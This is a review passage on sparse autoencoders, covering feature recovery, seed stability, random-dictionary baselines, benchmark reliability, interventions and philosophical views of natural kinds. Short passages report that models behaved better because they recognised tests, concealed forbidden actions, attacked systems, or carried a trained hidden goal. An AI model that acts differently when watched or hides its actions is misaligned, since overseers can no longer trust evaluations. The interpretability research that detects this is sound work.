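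The tests of ConSDL used artificial activations with 768 dimensions and about 60 active features each, in 16 settings that varied the number of features from 3,072 to 12,288 and how unequal their frequencies were. ConSDL recovered the features almost perfectly in every setting, while ordinary SAEs did well only in the easier ones. When all features were equally common, the average similarity between a TopK SAE's directions and the true ones fell from 0.98 with 3,072 features to 0.81 with 6,144 and 0.18 with 12,288.

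In the hardest of these settings, TopK SAEs missed the correct dictionary even though the data contained enough information to find it. The disagreement between seeds that Paulo and Belrose found therefore does not prove that a network has no dictionary of its own.

The gains on real networks were smaller. Choi and colleagues trained each method three times on activations from two vision models and two small language models, with several sizes and sparsity levels. The average similarity between matched directions in different runs was 0.84 for ConSDL, 17.6 per cent higher than the average of six SAE designs but only 1.9 per cent higher than the best of them. ConSDL led by more on how consistently the matched units fired, scoring 13.3 per cent above the best rival. The researchers suggest that real activations may have more features, more unequal frequencies, or a structure that sparse sums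 of directions don't capture.

Larger ConSDL dictionaries also contained finer concepts. In the vision model CLIP, a dictionary with 3,072 units had one unit for golden retrievers. The dictionary with 12,288 units had six related units, for features such as fur, tails, muzzles and puppies. It also used about four times as many units at once. ReLU and TopK SAEs kept nearly the same retriever latent at both sizes, with similarities of 0.99 and 0.98.

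Different kinds of stability don't always point to the same units. The method whose runs agree best is the one whose retriever unit did not survive growth. The old unit's similarity to the six new ones ranged from 0.65 to 0.75, though, so it could count as having persisted under a threshold of 0.7. CLIP may have both a general retriever feature and features for its parts, with each method finding some of them, but agreement between runs can't show whether it does.

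### Can every run be wrong in the same way?

Choi and colleagues tested whether methods that agree across runs are also more accurate. In their artificial data, methods whose runs had similar directions also tended to recover the true ones, with a correlation of 0.90, and the correlation for codes was 0.99. But the data were sparse sums of random directions, as ConSDL assumes, so a method that used this assumption well would be both consistent and correct. The same assumption could lead every run to the same wrong answer on data that don't fit it.

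PCA is the extreme case because two runs on the same data give the same components, apart from their signs and barring exact ties. Yet few people would conclude from this that the network's concepts are perpendicular and ranked by variance. A PCA basis also describes every activation exactly, with fewer directions than the atomic dictionary has. It falls outside Peng and colleagues' uniqueness theorem only because it generally uses all of its directions at once. The theorem thus identifies the best dictionary for someone who values sparsity, but it doesn't establish whether the network's later layers read their input in those units. Similarly, in Squires and Ravikumar's framework, an identifiability theorem can only compare explanations that meet its assumptions.

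Agreement between seeds can also be high at a bad setting. The feature mixing that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found at low L0 would recur with a new seed, because training favours it. Gerasimov and colleagues found that lowering k from 80 to 32 in their GPT-2 SAEs raised the share of stable latents from 50 to 62 per cent. An analyst who chose k by agreement between seeds would pick 32, and might get latents that consistently mix the same features. In SAEs with an L1 penalty, 81 per cent of latents were stable, but these SAEs explained less of the variance than TopK SAEs with a similar L0.

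Duplicates can also inflate the score, because dictionaries that repeat their easiest concepts will match each other. ConSDL's runs on CLIP had an average similarity of 0.78 with the full method and 0.85 without the term that keeps co-active units apart. But without that term, 5,564 of the 12,288 units were near-copies of others, compared with about one in the full method.

The more the runs differ, the harder it is for a shared bias to explain their agreement. Runs that differ only in seed share the data, the network and the method, so they are the weakest test. Changing the data is a better test, so the matches of 26 to 59 per cent are stronger evidence than a similar figure for seeds would be. Peng and colleagues also compared the two embedding models. About 11,000 of the 131,072 latents in the largest Gemini SAE, or 8 per cent, had a counterpart in the Nemotron SAE that fired on the same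 texts with a correlation of at least 0.7. They included latents for mechanical bearings, trade tariffs and comments in source code. Chance is unlikely to explain these matches, because the two companies built their models separately. However, both SAEs were trained on the same texts by the same method, so a topic that stands out in the texts could produce a matching pair even if neither model uses it as a unit.

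## What would show that a concept belongs to the model and not to the analyst?

Researchers have often hoped for more from SAEs than latents that reappear. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) says a fundamental premise of SAEs is that training yields directions that "align with the true underlying model features". Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) says the company's researchers took up SAEs as "a potential path to an interpretable representation of any activation".

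The claim that a unit belongs to the model can mean at least four things.

- **Unique.** No other decomposition fits the activations as well under the same rules.
- **Persistent.** The unit appears again when the analyst changes the settings, the data or the random seed.
- **Used.** The rest of the network works with this unit when it computes its output.
- **Helpful.** The unit lets people predict, explain or change what the network does.

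A made-up network shows that latents can appear in every run and affect the output even when the later layers don't distinguish between them. Suppose an activation has two numbers, one for rain and one for snow, and the two rarely occur together. The later layers add the numbers and output "wet" if the total is at least 1. With varied data, the best sparse decomposition has one latent for rain and one for snow, and every run finds them. Switching off the rain latent on a rainy day stops the network from outputting "wet". But replacing a rain strength of 1 with a snow strength of 1 changes nothing, because the later layers use only the total. No good sparse decomposition has a single latent for that total, because a latent halfway between the two directions would miss half of the squared length of every rainy or snowy activation.

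Rain and snow are unique and persistent here, and switching them off has effects, but the later layers do not distinguish between them. Earlier layers may well distinguish them, so a claim that the network uses a concept has to specify which part uses it.

A concept can also persist because of the data alone. Korznikov and colleagues cite earlier work in which SAEs found features in language models with random weights, which have no learned structure.

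A unit can be useful even if nobody has shown that it is one of the model's own. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the measured rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to zero because the model had become good at recognising tests. Researchers derived a direction for this awareness from a single pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it, and the rate rose to roughly 8 per cent. Google DeepMind presents this as a success that needed only partial understanding, and notes that SAEs did no better.

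### Can SAEs beat a random dictionary?

Korznikov and colleagues first tested SAEs on artificial 100-dimensional activations built from 3,200 known features in random directions, with about 20 present at a time. They gave each SAE the correct number of latents and the correct L0, then looked for latents with a similarity above 0.8 to each feature.

When all the features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of them. The BatchTopK SAE found 3 of the 3,200 features. A TopK SAE found 99.9 per cent, so the data contained enough information to recover them. When some features were much more common than others, as in real networks, all four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the other three 7 to 9 per cent.

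Those figures look better if we count occurrences instead of features. The most common features were present in about one input in 16 and the rarest in one in 316,000, and the SAEs recovered almost exclusively common ones. An SAE that found exactly the most common 8 per cent of features would cover about 55 per cent of all occurrences, and one that found exactly the most common 43 per cent would cover about 99 per cent. An SAE can therefore describe much of what happens on a typical input while missing most of the features. That may be good enough for a monitoring tool, but a claim to have recovered an ontology depends on how many of the features the SAE found, however rare they are.

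Nobody has such a list for a real network, so the researchers compared ordinary SAEs with versions whose learning was restricted. Each latent has an encoder direction, which determines when it fires, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction.

- In the frozen decoder, the decoder directions are random and never change. The encoder learns as usual.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, the decoder directions start at random and can turn by at most 37 degrees, which keeps their similarity to the starting point at 0.8 or more. The encoder again learns as usual.
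- In the frozen encoder, the encoder directions are random and never change. The SAE learns only the thresholds and the decoder.

The main tests used SAEs with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160 on one layer of Gemma 2 2B. For interpretability, one language model described a latent and another used the description to predict where it would fire. The best baseline scored 0.87 and the trained SAE 0.90. For probing, a classifier had to recognise a concept, such as a profession or a language, from a single latent. The baseline scored 0.69 and the trained SAE 0.72, where guessing gives 0.5. Causal editing involved transferring latent values, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris", to make the model place Paris in Japan while still writing that Parisians speak French. The baseline scored 0.73 and the trained SAE 0.72.

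No single baseline achieved all of this. The probing score comes from the frozen decoder, which scored only 0.55 on editing, and the editing score comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which scored only 0.66 on probing. The frozen decoder's 0.55 is barely better than making no edit, which would score about 0.5 because the editing score averages success at changing the target with success at leaving everything else alone. Across three layers of two models, trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing, even with only three training runs each.

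Calling the soft-frozen decoder "random" also understates how much it can learn. A direction that turns by 37 degrees is 0.8 times its random start plus 0.6 times a learned direction. That learned component is large, since a random direction in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activations typically has a similarity of only about 0.02 to any given feature. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a latent has practically no chance of being able to turn far enough to match a given feature. This is correct for an exact match, but the latent can still reach a similarity of 0.6.

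The researchers also tried two stricter limits. The table gives the largest component that training could add under each limit, with the frozen decoder and the ordinary SAE for comparison.

| Largest learned component | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (frozen decoder) | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
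| 0.60 (soft-frozen decoder) | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| No limit (ordinary SAE) | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

Editing improves as the learned component grows from zero to 0.6, so the baseline's success at editing probably depends heavily on what it learned. Probing shows no such trend. Probing selects the best of 73,728 latents for each concept, and some will fit by luck. The closest of that many random directions to any given direction typically has a similarity of about 0.09 to it, more than four times the usual value for a single random direction.

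The interpretability result also needs careful interpretation, because the score depends on when a latent fires, and the encoder can still learn this when the decoder is soft-frozen. The frozen encoder is the better test of random firing patterns, and only about 30 per cent of its latents scored above 0.7.

The baselines show that a good score does not prove an SAE has found real features, because an SAE whose directions are mostly random can score nearly as well as an ordinary one. Korznikov and colleagues add that their result is "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm", which seems right. Retraining with another seed would expose the soft-frozen decoder, because even if two runs each turned a latent as far as possible towards the same feature, the two versions would have a similarity of only about 0.36, well below the usual threshold of 0.7.

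### How reliable are the benchmarks?

The 0.03 gap in probing scores between the ordinary SAE and the frozen decoder is too small for the test to detect reliably. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined six quality measures from SAEBench, the standard test suite. Repeating the one-latent probing test on the same SAE with different random seeds gave scores with a standard deviation of 0.009, so two single runs have to differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be trustworthy. Korznikov and colleagues averaged three training runs, but scores varied even more across those runs than across Chanin's repeated tests, and the gap was not statistically significant.

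Two of the measures test the removal of a concept. In spurious correlation removal, researchers train a classifier on biased data, such as a set where every doctor is male. They then switch off the latents tied to gender and measure how much of the bias disappears. In targeted probe perturbation, they switch off the latents that matter most for recognising one profession and check that classifiers for other professions still work. When Chanin switched off 500 latents at a time, scores on both measures fell as training went on, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one.

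Both measures also did badly on artificial data with 16,384 known features. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on this data, each with 4,096 latents, and built a perfect one by hand from the 4,096 most common features. At its standard setting, spurious correlation removal ranked the perfect SAE below 11 of the trained ones. Targeted probe perturbation was essentially uncorrelated with how closely the latents matched the features. Chanin recommends using neither. Results that rest on them, possibly including some of the evidence for Matryoshka SAEs, need checking.

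Probing did much better. Its scores correlated with the SAEs' true quality at between 0.48 and 0.87 on tasks involving features that the SAEs had room for. But probing stops separating better SAEs from worse ones well before they are perfect. With 16 latents per task, nearly every trained SAE recognised single features with over 99 per cent accuracy, although the average similarity between an SAE's latents and the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

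The most reliable measure was a version of probing with 113 datasets instead of the usual 5. Even with this measure, four similar Matryoshka SAEs were hard to tell apart. Of 34 scores, only seven distinguished these SAEs better than chance, and four of those measured reconstruction. Reconstruction is thus the easiest property to measure precisely, but it can be good even when the latents are wrong.

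Chanin could not check interpretability scores or causal editing against known features, because interpretability scores require real text and causal editing requires a real language model. The baselines came closest to ordinary SAEs on these two measures, and nobody has yet shown that either one indicates whether an SAE has the correct units.

### What a successful intervention shows

Interventions are the usual evidence that a network uses a unit. To a first approximation, adding a small amount ε of a direction d to an activation changes the score of an output word by

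ε g·d,

where g is the gradient, the direction in which the score rises fastest. The change is zero only if d is exactly perpendicular to g. With 2,304 dimensions, a random d of length one typically has about 1/48 of the effect of an equally long step along g, and a harder push can make up the difference. Almost every direction therefore has some effect.

A large effect does not show that a concept belongs to the model either. If "blue" and "square" each raise the score of a word, their sum raises it by the total of the two, since g·(b + s) = g·b + g·s. Pushing an activation towards "blue square" will therefore have a strong and sensible effect whether the network represents blue squares with one concept or two.

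Editing tests often involve many latents at once, which makes them even harder to interpret. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) used a SAEBench method that searches for the smallest set of latents needed to change a city's country in Gemma 2 2B. Starting from 5,000 records, the method selected 2,828 latents in a TopK SAE and 12,900 in a ReLU SAE, out of about 65,000 in each. An edit that uses a fifth of the dictionary may work well, but it doesn't identify any latent as the model's unit for countries. Being able to pick such large sets may also help explain why partly random dictionaries do well at editing.

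Hoang and colleagues then checked whether a latent has the same effect in different contexts. In each context, they rebuilt an activation with and without the latent, ran both versions through the rest of the network and recorded how the scores of the output words changed. Few latents moved the scores in the same direction every time. Latents for facts about cities more often had effects with some structure, usually spread over several directions. Latents involved in copying words from the prompt, or in following made-up rules given there, mostly had effects with no simple pattern.

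This variation in effects is a problem for anyone who wants to steer a model with one latent, but it is weaker evidence against treating the copying latents as units. Suppose a latent's role is to copy whichever word followed the same phrase earlier in the prompt. Removing it should lower the score of "enlarged" in one prompt and of a different word in the next, even though its role is the same in both.

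A failed intervention can mislead too. Google DeepMind lists self-repair among the obstacles to reverse-engineering a network. When a researcher removes one component, others may compensate, so a unit that the network normally uses can look irrelevant.

Interventions are more informative when rival units predict different results, as with swapping rain for snow. Ablating the latent for "short" and steering along curves worked in a similar way. To compare a broad weekday latent with the seven latents that replace it in a larger SAE, an analyst can change Monday to Tuesday and leave everything else alone. If the output stays the same, the later layers need only the broad category for that prompt. The result will probably depend on the prompt, because a model needs the exact day to complete "the day after Monday is" but perhaps not to predict that "morning" could come next.

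### Neurons as the model's own units

Another option is to study the network's existing units instead of a learned dictionary. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that "a network's own mechanisms are its legible building blocks". This contradicts the usual reading of early examples such as the neuron for cats and cars. Cammarata blames much of the confusion on flaws in the older networks and weak tools.

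Improving the architecture of Inception v1, without changing its size or training data, made 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret. Cammarata trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. A single neuron responded to many kinds of car in the small versions, while separate neurons responded to specific cars in the large ones. Preliminary checks of the language model Qwen3-32B suggest that about 90 per cent of its neurons have one main function, if positive and negative activations are counted separately.

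If this holds up, granularity would be a property of the network, because the car neurons become finer when the network grows, not when an analyst enlarges a dictionary. There is also good reason to think the network uses individual neurons, since it applies its nonlinear function to each one separately. But someone still has to decide how weak an activation to count and what counts as one job, and Cammarata accepts that the percentages depend on these choices. The essay presents its argument as a working hypothesis.

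*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a pseudonymous forum post from Goodfire, reports that removing the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activations raised a model's loss by only 2.9 per cent. This is evidence of sparsity, meaning that few neurons matter at a time, but a neuron can be important on a few inputs without standing for one concept.

### Kinds, patterns and purposes

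If the model's answer to one prompt depends on the exact day, and its answer to another depends only on whether that day is a weekday, it is unclear whether either is *the* model's concept. Philosophers have long faced the same difficulty with the classes that scientists use.

On a traditional realist view, some classes, called natural kinds, exist independently of any observer. Chemical elements and biological species are the usual candidates. One proposal is that the members of a natural kind behave alike under the laws of nature. Similarly, a kind in a network would be a class whose members the network processes in the same way. The weekday latent would mark a kind where the network processes all seven days alike, and the seven finer latents would mark kinds where it processes them differently. Enlarging a dictionary could then change whether the SAE has a latent for a kind, but it could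 not create or destroy the kind itself.

In *What are the true clusters?* (2015), Hennig doubts that any classification has this kind of authority. The paper starts from constructivism, the view that people build their picture of the world through perception and communication. Experience constrains that picture, but people have access to reality only through observation.

Hennig also draws on the philosopher Hasok Chang's "active scientific realism." Chang defines reality as whatever is not subject to one's will, and knowledge as the ability to act without being frustrated by reality's resistance. On this view, natural kinds are the distinctions that people find they cannot escape. A good classification is one that people agree is legitimate and useful, but it doesn't have to be the only one.

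One example of resistance is the latent for words starting with S that missed "short". Anyone who relied on it to predict the model's spelling would have been wrong about that word. Similarly, a weekday latent works well unless someone needs to know which day it is. By Hennig's standard, an analyst can legitimately use either the weekday latent or the seven finer ones, but should state the purpose of the choice.

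Hennig separates realist aims, such as finding species, from constructive ones, such as dividing data into convenient groups. Looking for a model's own concepts is a realist aim. Even then, he argues, the researcher has to decide what counts as real. Biologists often define a species by whether its members could interbreed, but their data may describe genes or appearance. The same data can also contain clusters for families and subspecies, so finding the species requires outside knowledge of how much similarity interbreeding produces.

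He also reports Ian Hacking's proposal to tie natural kinds to human activity and utility. For a network's own concepts, the relevant utility would presumably be lowering its training loss. The toy network that grouped A with B because that improved its predictions would then have one kind where a human observer sees two.

Daniel Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) counts a pattern in data as real if it permits a description shorter than a full listing of the data. The description may contain errors, so one person can use a simple pattern with many exceptions while another uses a detailed one with few, and both patterns are real. A weekday latent gives the simpler description. Naming the day takes up to log₂ 7, or about 2.8, extra bits per mention but improves the reconstruction.

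This standard still excludes some dictionaries, such as one with a separate latent for every input, which only lists the data. Two latents that divided the mentions of weekdays between them at random would also fail, because the description would need an extra bit for each mention without reducing the error. But a dictionary that divided a circle into eight arcs would pass, and so would one with the same arcs turned by ten degrees. Dennett's standard also concerns what an observer can gain from a pattern. In the weather example, rain, snow and their total are all real patterns in the activations, but the later layers use only the total.

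John Dupré's *The Disorder of Things* (1993) defends a more permissive pluralism, in which real kinds can cut across each other. A cook has good reason to separate onions from lilies, although botanists long placed them in the same family, and neither is mistaken. On this view, latents can pick out real similarities even if they do not nest. An SAE with a latent for "blue square" and another with latents for "blue" and "square" could both do so. A broad latent for words that start with P could also be as real as the context-specific latents that replace it.

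On either Dennett's or Dupré's view, many latents can be real, but there is no single correct list of them. Researchers could still claim to have found some of a model's concepts, though they would still need evidence that the network uses each latent.

### Anthropic changes its priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team has published some of the most ambitious work on SAEs, including *Towards Monosemanticity* and *Scaling Monosemanticity*. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) announced that the team had moved away from its main aim of understanding networks fully "by decomposing them into interpretable components" and describing how these interact. The team now concentrates on work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing what models do at different levels of abstraction.

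Most of Lindsey's reasons are practical. Newer models can solve more tasks without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the written text may miss a problem. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to conceal forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out why. These are good reasons to work on something else, but they are not evidence that networks lack units of their own. The change does mean that a leading research group no longer treats a complete decomposition as its main goal and now judges its methods more by whether they help. An interest in several levels of abstraction also fits pluralism better than it fits the search for one canonical set.

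Google DeepMind had made a similar change a year earlier, after disappointing results. Its researchers had predicted that classifiers built on SAE latents would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. They still consider SAEs good for discovering things nobody thought to look for, such as a hidden goal that other researchers had trained into a model. When they already know what they want to study, they prefer to build a dataset for it. They do not rule out that the more ambitious programme could succeed with more time.

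Some newer tools don't use a dictionary. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues train one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model had recognised that it was being tested without saying so, and the researchers corroborated these findings with independent methods.

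With this method of describing activations in words, the analyst doesn't choose a dictionary size or an L0. But the descriptions divide an activation into whatever concepts the language has words for, so they are unlikely to reveal an ontology that differs from ours. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that training rewards reconstruction but does not explicitly reward faithful explanations. A fluent description could therefore be wrong for the same reason that an SAE with low reconstruction error can have the wrong latents.
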